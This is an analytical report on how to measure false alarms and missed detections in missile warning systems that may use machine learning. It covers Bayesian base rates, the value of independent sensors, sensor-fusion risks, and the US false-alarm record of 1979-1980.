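# Validating the false alarm and missed-detection rates of AI-enabled missile warning

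## What missile warning systems do and what counts as an error

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missiles after launch and warns a government of an attack before the warheads land. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how the United States controls its nuclear forces, work on the country's first big warning radars began in 1957. US warnings ultimately go to the president, who alone can order the use of the country's nuclear weapons and might have to decide within minutes. A false alarm, meaning a report of an attack when there is none, could help start a nuclear war by mistake. A missed detection, meaning a real launch that the system fails to report in time to be useful, could leave the country unable to respond.

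Officers and contractors now want to put machine learning (software that derives its rules from example data) into parts of this network. To measure how often such software would err, one must first define an error, and the definition depends a lot on where in the network one counts.

### One launch, from the plume to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater to the Senate Armed Services Committee (1980), is still the clearest public description of the US warning chain. It divides the chain into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. The order of events has changed much less since then than the equipment has.

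If an intercontinental missile is fired at North America from Russia, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its burning motor shortly after launch and compares the signature with those of missiles seen before. The same satellites have also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, so a heat signal alone indicates only a possible missile. Several minutes later, the missile rises into the beam of a radar in Alaska, Greenland or northern England. The radar tracks the object itself rather than its heat, so it works whether or not the motor is burning. A computer then uses the path to calculate where the object will come down. For missiles launched from submarines, the first radars to respond are those on the US east and west coasts.

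*Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account from the same period in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists what a coastal radar site reported: the type of object, the launch time, the predicted time and place of impact, the name of the site, and the operator's confidence that the report was valid. Satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center in Maryland. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so a duty officer in Nebraska would receive both the direct data on a submarine attack and NORAD's assessment of it. He received data from the remaining radars only after NORAD had processed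 them.

When something looks threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the command posts hold a missile display conference. They held more than 1,500 routine ones in 1979, some because a change in a sensor's position or set-up might produce odd readings. The conference ends when NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat to North America. If he thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brings in all senior personnel, including the president. When the senators reported in October 1980, nobody had ever convened one. Hays describes much the same sequence today, with participants including the Secretary of Defense and U.S. Strategic Command, SAC's successor in the nuclear role.

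All of this has to happen during the missile's flight. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. Hays puts it at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for a missile launched from a nearby submarine. The first missiles to arrive from submarines could also destroy radars and command posts, so the warning system might be intact for only part of the attack.

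The sequence follows a design rule called dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that use different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, should confirm an attack. A forest fire that triggers a satellite detection will not show up on radar as an object in flight. The rule is less strict than its name suggests. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that an alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The 1985 account makes an exception for early and substantial evidence from one source, and Hays thinks that the present infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. These statements are compatible if "alert" means different things in each. The difference still matters for measuring errors, because wherever one kind of sensor can prompt people to act, no second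 kind checks its false alarms first.

### Four levels of counting

Errors can arise, and a tester can count them, at four points along the chain.

| Level | One event is | False alarm | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detection | a signal above the sensor's threshold | heat or an echo from something other than a missile | the missile's signal never crosses the threshold |
| Missile track | a run of detections that software joins into one moving object and labels a missile | the object is no missile | software discards a real missile as clutter |
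| Attack report | a message or display at a command post showing missiles on their way | there is no attack, whatever produced the message | no message arrives, or it arrives too late |
| Conference | a threat assessment or missile attack conference | officials convene it and there is no attack | officials dismiss a real attack, or convene too late |

The last row excludes missile display conferences because so many of them are held for routine matters. Including them would count sensor maintenance as false alarms.

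A false alarm can occur at one level of a warning system and not at another, as happened on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the display in the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there called a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference, the second mainly to close the incident and make sure everybody knew that no attack was under way. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

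The cause was one faulty chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. To test the lines, that equipment continuously sent filler messages in the format of a real attack message, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s in messages to various command posts.

At the sensor level, neither satellites nor radars had reported a missile, so a tester scoring raw detections or tracks would have recorded no errors that night. At the level of attack reports there were many errors, and the number depends on whether one counts each change of a display, each command post affected, or the whole episode once. At the conference level there was one threat assessment conference, called largely to end the matter, and no missile attack conference. Three days later NORAD reran the same configuration to find the fault, false attacks appeared again,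 and the bomber crews started their engines again. Counting this as a second false alarm or as part of the repair is defensible, provided that the counting rule is fixed before anybody looks at the data.

Usually, false alarms far outnumber real events. *Inaugural fight tonight winning innovation project currently in software*, an article from Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Almost all of these false alarms are dismissed at the sensor or track level. These figures imply about five real events a month, which would be very few if the count included every short-range missile fired in a war, so "real event" presumably means something narrower.

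A developer who tests a machine-learning detection algorithm on stored satellite data learns about the first two rows of the table but not the third. No test of this kind, however large, would have revealed the problem with the chip.

An error at one level can also cause an error at another. In June 1980 the crews quickly recognized that the data were false, but Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion afterwards and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that came just after the false data. If they could not have, a false alarm at the report level would have caused a missed detection at the conference level. Error rates measured separately for each level on quiet days would not show this.

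### Errors that a yes-or-no score hides

So far each event has been either right or wrong. Several of the errors that matter most leave the yes-or-no answer correct.

A warning that arrives too late to be of use counts as a missed detection. A report eight minutes after launch leaves time to confer if the missile is intercontinental, but perhaps none if it came from a submarine close to the coast, so the same delay can be a success in one case and a missed detection in the other. The deadline also depends on who will use the warning, since a bomber crew and the president need it at different times. A test record should state the deadline and give the spread of reporting times for each type of launch.

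A system can correctly warn of an attack but miscount the missiles. A radar that reports twenty missiles when two hundred are coming would pass a detection test but badly misinform everyone who relies on it. The Air Force treated counting as a separate measure of performance, and the 1985 account mentions plans to give the coastal radars more power to improve their count. Counts also help people recognise false alarms. The command posts disbelieved the June 1980 data partly because the numbers kept changing without any pattern that a real attack would produce. People cannot recognise false data this way when the pattern is believable, as it was in the simulated attack that someone accidentally fed into NORAD's computers the previous November.

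A warning system can also detect a real object but misjudge what it is or where it will land. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as troop training. The launches were real, so they count as hits on a detection score. But one of them generated an unusual "threat fan", the area in which a missile might come down, and this led to a threat assessment conference about an attack that did not exist. In October 1979 a radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. To catch either error, a tester would need to score object type and impact point separately from detection.

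### Where machine learning could enter

Learned software could filter infrared clutter, classify tracks, combine data from different sensors, or summarise the result for a crew. Public evidence on these uses is uneven, and almost all of it concerns plans.

As far as public sources show, the missile warning systems in service use older forms of automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. Saltini and colleagues mention threat-assessment algorithms that already combine the raw feeds. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* announces new ground software for missile warning that is "more automated" with the infrared sensors. That description does not by itself show that the software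 uses machine learning.

The satellites have also changed. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, more than fifty years after the first launch. Infrared warning now relies mainly on their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, and newer satellites are on the way. This is a change of hardware, not an adoption of AI, but it affects any estimate of error rates. The new sensors respond to different things, so the alarm record of the old ones can't be applied to them without checking.

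Clutter filtering and track classification are closest to operational service. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that the contractor Northrop Grumman had developed machine learning software that removes 80% of the false missile tracks from the current satellites, with operational use scheduled for 2025. It is not publicly clear whether it went into use then. Agahi describes the software as judging an object by features such as its speed, shape and altitude. If there are 1,200 false alarms for each real event, an 80% cut would still leave 240. John Stengel, a director at the company, told the defense news outlet C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so the problem the filter addresses is growing. He also said the aim was to ensure that no real missile is filtered out by mistake.

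An 80% reduction in false tracks means little without knowing how many real launches the filter saw in testing and how many of them it kept. A filter that discarded 80% of all tracks at random would also remove about 80% of the false ones, but it would lose about 80% of the real missiles too. A team of Space Force personnel has proposed a machine learning filter for the same large volume of tracks, and Space Systems Command lists that project as in software development.

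Sensor fusion and summaries for crews are still proposals. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited bids for the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), AI software to merge satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It would produce displays for operators and alerts with confidence scores, for use by analysts or in automated workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses the project alongside the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The solicitation does not mention nuclear warning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software would ever contribute to the warnings that reach the president.

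Its terms still give some indication of what buyers measure. The Unit sets figures for the volume of data and for delay (at most five seconds, and preferably two, between receiving data and displaying them), but not for false alarms or missed detections. Bidders must supply documentation so that the government can evaluate their models and data. A demonstrated ability to validate a model against representative operational test cases is only a "differentiator", a feature that would favor one bid over another. The first demonstrations will be in an unclassified test environment, which presumably rules out most real warning data.

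Fusion software that merges everything into one picture could weaken dual phenomenology by preventing crews from comparing separate feeds. In June 1980 people found the error by comparing the feed straight from the sensors with the one NORAD had processed, and SAC afterwards told its duty officer to make that comparison under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Without that comparison, an error in the merging would be a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats both checks together. The Unit requires transparent reasoning and a record of where data came from, which helps if crews can still see the separate feeds and have time to look at them.

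Outsiders cannot easily establish how much further the military has gone. Saltini and colleagues say that significant portions of nuclear command and control remain classified, and that they partly inferred from open sources where AI is or might be used. The current infrared satellites have passed formal certification for the nuclear mission, which is meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended, but Hays notes that the Pentagon's directives and instructions for certification are classified. He asks, but does not answer, how that assurance could extend to machine learning that fuses or cues warning data.

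## Working out how likely an alarm is to be true

To judge whether a particular alarm is true, one needs the base rate as well as the detector's false alarm and missed-detection rates. The base rate is how often real attacks occur in the period the detector examines. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers into the predictive value of the alarm, which is the probability that an attack is real given that the alarm has sounded.

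### Counting true and false alarms

The probability that an alarm is true is the number of real alarms a detector would raise over a very long time, divided by the total number of alarms it would raise. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), a study of students on an introductory machine learning course, uses the example of a medical test that always catches a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 50 healthy people test positive for each sick person who does, so someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of being ill. People who ignore the base rate tend to answer 95%, and counting cases instead of using percentages is a known remedy for this mistake.

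In symbols, let *A* be an attack and *W* a warning. Then

$$P(A\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(W\mid A)\,P(A)+P(W\mid \text{no }A)\,P(\text{no }A)}$$

Here *P(A)* is the base rate of attacks, *P(W | A)* is the probability of detecting an attack, and *P(W | no A)* is the false alarm probability. The numerator covers only real alarms, while the denominator covers all alarms.

Now take an invented detector. Every ten minutes it either reports an attack to a command post or stays silent, which makes 52,560 decisions a year. When there is no attack, the probability of a false report is 1 in 100,000 per decision. It detects 99.9% of attacks, and attacks come once in 1,000 years, each within a single ten-minute decision. The sum is short:

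- False alarms per year: 52,560 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.53.
- Real alarms per year: 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001.
- Predictive value: 0.000999 / (0.000999 + 0.5256) ≈ 0.0019, or about 1 in 530.

So the crews would get a false alarm roughly every two years, and about 529 of every 530 alarms would be false.

This detector is right in 99.999% of its decisions, but a detector that was switched off would be right in 99.999998% of them, because there is almost never an attack to miss. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a system keeps correctly reporting "no attack", its operators come to believe it is more accurate than it is.

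Better detection would hardly raise the predictive value. If the detector caught every attack, the value would still be about 1 in 530, and if it caught only half, about 1 in 1,050. Reducing the false alarm probability would help much more, but it would have to fall 500-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100 million per decision, before an alarm was as likely to be true as false. At that level, false alarms would occur about once in 1,000 years, as rarely as attacks.

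Software that detects break-ins on computer networks has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how useful such a detector can be. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with the rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000. These figures are several years old and can't be compared directly with a rate per ten minutes of missile watching, but they show that the field knew about the base rate and still built detectors whose false alarm rates were far too high for it.

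### The same alarm during a crisis

Suppose that a crisis lasts 13 days and carries a 1% chance of attack. The detector makes 1,872 decisions in that time, so one should expect 0.01872 false alarms and 0.00999 real ones. The predictive value is 0.00999 / (0.00999 + 0.01872), or about 35%, whereas an alarm from the same detector in an ordinary year would almost certainly be false.

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection probability divided by the false alarm probability. Here that is 0.999 / 0.00001, or about 100,000. In an ordinary year, the odds of attack in a given ten minutes start at about 1 to 53 million, and an alarm raises them to about 1 to 530. In the crisis they start at about 1 to 187,000, and the same ratio raises them to about 1 to 2.

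The Cuban Missile Crisis is usually said to have lasted 13 days, from 15 to 28 October 1962, but US forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days. The 30-day figure comes from the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), which models mathematically how false alarms might start a US-Russian war. If the same 1% chance is spread over 30 days, the predictive value drops to 19%.

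The calculation also makes a more doubtful assumption, that the false alarm probability stays the same in a crisis. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions, since a system learns mostly from peacetime data. People may also interpret the same data differently in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist cited by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD worried enough about sabotage that in a crisis it would treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. If the false alarm probability rose tenfold during the 13 days, the predictive value would be about 5% instead of 35%.

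Blair also reported that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence is already positive, so one sensor is enough. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence to a Bayesian prior, the probability assigned before new evidence arrives. By that comparison, the formula is wrong to ignore how large the prior is. A 1% chance of attack and a 20% chance would both count as one positive sign out of three, yet with the detector in the worked example, an alarm is 35% likely to be real in the first case and more than 90% likely in the second.

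### A base rate nobody can measure

The figure of once in 1,000 years is invented, and research cannot replace it with a measured one. No country with a missile warning system has yet suffered a nuclear missile attack, and a record with no attacks is little help in estimating how rare they are. The American system is roughly 65 years old. If attacks came once in 100 years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 52%. At once in 1,000 years it would be 94%, so the record is consistent with both rates.

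Some analysts estimate the probability anyway. *What Are the Odds* (2018) applies Bayes' theorem to the limited evidence on three pathways to nuclear war and arrives at a combined probability that it describes as quite high. Such an estimate needs care before it goes into the sum above. If it includes wars that begin with the warned country's own mistaken launch, it is the wrong quantity, because no attack comes before those. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, who in 1995 applied the same theorem to US nuclear warning in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, accept that a small base of evidence makes the probabilities fuzzy and treat the uncertainty about them as a problem in its own right. (They call missed signals Type I errors and false alerts Type II, the reverse of the labels one gets by testing the hypothesis of no attack, so it is safer to spell the errors out.)

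The base rate changes with political tension, and an adversary can respond to it. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an attacker could exploit a watch officer's belief that a surprise strike is unlikely, for example by encouraging the officer to mistake a nuclear explosion for a meteorite. If a country dismissed every peacetime alarm because each had only a 1 in 530 chance of being true, its enemies would have a reason to attack in peacetime.

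The sensible course is to report what the tester can in principle measure, the likelihood ratio, and then show the predictive value over a range of base rates wide enough that most readers will find their own view somewhere in it. For the worked detector:

| Chance of attack | Probability that an alarm is real | False alarms per 100 million decisions at which an alarm is as likely true as false |
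|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.2% | 2 |
| Once in 100 years | 2% | 19 |
| 0.1% in a 13-day crisis | 5% | 53 |
| 1% in a 13-day crisis | 35% | 530 |
| 10% in a 13-day crisis | 84% | 5,300 |

The detector itself produces 1,000 false alarms per 100 million decisions, so its alarms are more likely to be true than false only in the last row. The break-even point, where an alarm is equally likely to be true or false, is a 1.9% chance of attack over the 13 days. This is probably the most useful single number to report, since an official who can't say whether the chance of attack is 3% or 5% may still be sure that it is above 1.9%.

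Barrett and colleagues enter their uncertain inputs as probability distributions and draw from them at random many times to get a spread of results. They had no historical case from which to estimate the chance that leaders would launch on a mistaken warning in a crisis, so they allowed any value from 0 to 1. That range fairly reflects how little is known, but treating all its values as equally likely is an assumption that no data support.

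### What a second sensor adds

The same arithmetic shows the value of dual phenomenology. The detector in the worked example can be paired with a second one that has the same error rates, with both required to alarm in the same ten minutes. If their errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, the probability of a joint false alarm is 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. False alarms then come about once in 190,000 years. At one attack in 1,000 years, the predictive value rises from 0.2% to 99.5%. The drawback is small, since the pair misses 0.2% of attacks instead of 0.1%.

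Confirmation from one extra sensor can make an alarm much more likely to be true, but this gain depends almost entirely on the sensors' errors being independent. Notes in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018) summarise a 1987 analysis in which Ashton Carter argues that redundant sensors are very unlikely to report falsely at the same time, but that the system may defeat itself if they share a way of failing.

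To see how much sharing is too much, let a fraction *s* of each sensor's false alarms come from causes that set off both sensors together. With *f* as the false alarm probability of one sensor, the joint probability becomes

$$sf+\big((1-s)f\big)^2$$

The second term is the independent coincidence, at most 1 in 10 billion. The first is far larger unless *s* is tiny.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Both sensors alarm falsely | Probability that a joint alarm is real |
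|---|---|---|
| None | once in 190,000 years | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | once in 1,900 years | 65% |
| 1% | once in 190 years | 16% |
| 10% | once in 19 years | 2% |

If just 1% of the false alarms have a common cause, the second sensor cuts the false alarm rate by a factor of 100, not 100,000. Removing every independent false alarm from both sensors would still leave the common-cause ones, so the predictive value would stay at 16%. A third sensor exposed to the same causes wouldn't raise it either. For a joint alarm to be at least as likely true as false, the common-cause share has to be below about 0.2%, or two false alarms in a thousand. At 0.53 false alarms a year, one sensor would need about 1,900 years to produce a thousand.

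Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, cites the simulated attack of November 1979, caused by a training tape, as an example of a complete common cause. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data expected in a real attack, so Lin thinks that an AI integrating every warning sensor would almost certainly have judged the attack real, and that only somebody able to look outside the sensor data could have known better. His conclusion holds if the AI takes its data from the point where the tape went in. An AI fed directly by the satellites and radar sites would have received none of the tape's data.

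A government that could wait a few minutes for a second sensor but acts on the first gives up a lot of information about whether the alarm is real. Barrett and colleagues assume that both the United States and Russia wait for two families of sensors in calm periods (launch under attack) and accept one in a crisis (launch on warning), though they acknowledge a debate about whether either country does so. In the earlier example of a 13-day crisis with a 1% common-cause share, an alarm from the satellites alone is 35% likely to be real. If officials wait and the radar also detects an attack, the probability rises to 98%. If they wait and a working radar that should have detected the missiles by then detects nothing, it falls to about 1 in 1,900.

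Soviet procedure called for an even longer wait. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the leadership could respond to an alarm with a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which a faulty satellite or a stray training tape would not produce.

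### Does learned sensor fusion undo the second check?

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that fusion software is undermining dual phenomenology in China. They accept that China now has both large warning radars and infrared satellites and could require the two to agree. But Chinese military writers prize fast reaction, and researchers linked to the armed forces, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have published methods that combine a target's measured features from several sensors into one output. Richter and Tom reason that once the command centre receives only a single output, staff may be unable to trace it back to separate sensors. Under time pressure, staff may also prefer a confident combined output to waiting for two independent ones to agree.

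Suppose that fusion software wrongly declares an attack once in 10 million decisions, regardless of what its sensors report. That error rate is a hundred times lower than the rate for the detector in the worked example, but it still reduces the probability that an alarm is true from 99.5% to about 16%. The drop is the same when 1% of the detectors' false alarms have a common cause.

Fusing sensor data also has advantages. Richter and Tom acknowledge that it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. It also preserves information that two separate yes-or-no verdicts discard, since two signals that each fall just short of a threshold may together be strong evidence of an attack. In theory, a detector that weighs all the raw measurements correctly can never do worse than one that receives only the two verdicts. But to weigh them correctly, the designer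 would need to know how often each combination of readings occurs when there is no attack, including combinations that occur once in centuries, and there is no data on those to learn from.

It is much less certain that China has given up the second check than that fusion could defeat it. Richter and Tom write in their article's summary that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, but they concede in the conclusion that outsiders can't judge this with high confidence. Their evidence is mostly journal papers, and the titles of the fusion papers are about recognising ballistic missile targets, which missile defence also requires. Some of the other Chinese papers they cite study the false alarms of infrared satellites alone, work one would also expect from a military that keeps the warnings from its different sensors separate. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick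 and McFaul examined thousands of Chinese military tenders from 2023 and 2024 and found requests for data fusion algorithms, but general interest in fusion doesn't show that China uses it in nuclear warning.

Chinese expert opinion is mixed too. Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) reports that an academic at Dalian Maritime University expects AI to make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely, while other Chinese experts fear it will speed up escalation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a continuing debate in China about the vulnerabilities of using AI on early warning data.

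The most concrete evidence of Chinese fusion comes from The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025), which reports on a prototype platform that a Chinese team described in the journal *Modern Radar*. The platform gathers tracking data, launch alerts, threat warnings and identification results from existing warning systems. Because it pools them, a single fault in the platform could corrupt everything. But each system has already produced its own launch alerts by then, and a command centre could go on displaying them side by side.

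Richter and Tom name three signs that would count against their view: fused outputs that are only advisory, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion among Chinese leaders of the risk of false alarms. They see few of these now. By Bayes' rule, though, the lack of such signs is weak evidence if they would be missing whether or not the view is right. Saalman notes that China's official publications have historically offered guiding principles on its nuclear forces rather than operational detail, so a Chinese rule requiring two sensors to agree might well not be public.

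Of the three signs, separate algorithms would do the most to preserve the second check, in China or elsewhere, provided their errors are independent. Falcone and colleagues observe that real missile launches are too rare to train such systems well, so developers will rely on simulated launches based on intelligence about the adversary's missiles. If the infrared and radar algorithms are both trained on the same inaccurate simulation, they can make the same mistake at the same time.

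## Reading the record of past false alarms

The last section worked with invented false alarm rates. The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980, when a run of false alerts led the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask Hart and Goldwater for an investigation. The two senators published how many conferences the command posts had held at each level:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Both periods |
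|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, on a possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 3,703 routine conferences was a false alarm in the strict sense, because nobody reported an attack. Hart and Goldwater trace them all to a sensor detecting something physical or to a change in a sensor's set-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in 1985 that the Pentagon's command center began a display conference whenever NORAD's sensors detected a missile launch. A Soviet test missile would therefore have added one to the total even if everybody identified it correctly within minutes.

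The 147 conferences on possible threats come closer to being false alarms. In each, duty officers had a detection that might have been a missile heading for North America, and they had to find out whether it was. These conferences count as false alarms only if reporting a possible attack counts as reporting an attack. A tester comparing new software with this figure would need to know how sure the officers were when they called each conference, which the senators don't report.

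The totals can also change even if the system is wrong just as often. Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in early 1980, and the senators do not explain why. More Soviet test launches or more adjustments to the sensors would have produced the rise.

The table leaves out one clear kind of false alarm, in which computers or communication lines sent out false attack data without any sensor input. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

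Two longer series often appear in writing about accidental nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues report between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. These must be conferences on possible threats, since there were 1,544 routine ones in 1979 alone. The other series gives a total of 20,784 "false indications" for 1977 to 1984, or 2,598 a year. That is close to the average of 2,469 routine conferences a year that Hart and Goldwater reported, so the total very probably counts routine conferences, and almost none of it is evidence of false alarms.

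### Real objects that looked like an attack

Real objects triggered false alarms in the warning system almost from the beginning. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which officers soon recognised as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to declassified documents on false alarms.

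The alert of 3 October 1979 was more frightening. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom wrote to Brzezinski later that day, in the memorandum *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered a wider conference that would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

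Hart and Goldwater blamed the falling rocket body, but officials were less certain in their memoranda at the time. Two days after the alert, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that investigators had considered a decaying Soviet space object and now thought it less probable. The radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles, and nobody had found a malfunction. He thought they might never know the cause. Investigators may have learned more in the following year, or a tentative explanation may have come to be treated as fact by the time it reached the Senate.

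In the Soviet training launches of March 1980, one missile's predicted impact area took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll. Odom thought that the duty officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it. (He mentions two missile tracks where the senators count four missiles.)

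### False attacks from inside the computers

The other two threat assessment conferences were not caused by objects in the sky. On 9 November 1979, shortly before 9 a.m. according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, displays in Colorado, the Pentagon and Maryland showed a simulated Soviet attack that had entered NORAD's live system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave the details in a report to Carter, which Brzezinski's office forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the data were inconsistent. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. The infrared satellites detected none either. The conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes, but fighters had already taken off,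 as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard.

Brown assured Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the chance of a repeat, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. On 5 March a computer at a radar site not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. On 6 March an operator in Australia, following a wrong instruction, set a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test, and simulated data went out as real. The rule had not prevented this error, but it limited the damage. Everyone involved in the test had received 72 hours' notice, so they recognised the mistake at once and no forces reacted.

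The chip that caused the false alerts of June 1980 first malfunctioned on 28 May. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds that day and that nobody acted on it. On 3 June the false data came and went for about half an hour, and at one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly already landed. Engineers then changed the software to catch a repeat of the error. In the rerun of 6 June the software did not catch it in time, and SAC's display showed some 2,000 missiles.

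*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, lists what the three episodes had in common: the same computer configuration, sudden large counts, and different numbers at different command posts at different times. That pattern pointed to a fault in how NORAD put its messages together, but the diagnosis was never quite complete. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

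The explanation of the November false alarm is also incomplete. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not replicate exactly how the test data had reached the live display, and he did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. If the October radar track is included, the cause remained partly uncertain in three of the four serious cases. A tester therefore can't assume that later repairs removed the causes, or exclude these events when estimating how often the next system will fail.

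### How many were serious

Sources differ on the number of serious alarms in these years, from four to seven, mostly because they apply different rules. Hart and Goldwater count four, all of them threat assessment conferences. Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, gets five by adding 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines that day, but the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Marsh counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980 in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

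A tester interested in attack reports might instead count each day on which false attack data reached a command post. There were six such days between November 1979 and June 1980: 9 November, 5 and 6 March, 28 May, and 3 and 6 June. They came from four separate faults, since the same chip caused the last three. Even four faults in seven months is well above the two or three a year that NORAD's spokesmen estimated from memory.

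Official figures for threat assessment conferences are also doubtful. Barrett and colleagues list either none or two for each year from 1977 to 1983. But on 21 June 1978, Odom told Brzezinski that a threat assessment call that afternoon had been the third of the year (*Daily Report Item*, 1978). A computer mistake at a radar in North Dakota had caused it. Officers doubted the alarm from the start because that radar is one of the last that an incoming missile would reach, and the call ended after seven minutes. Adding those three conferences to the senators' four brings the total to seven.

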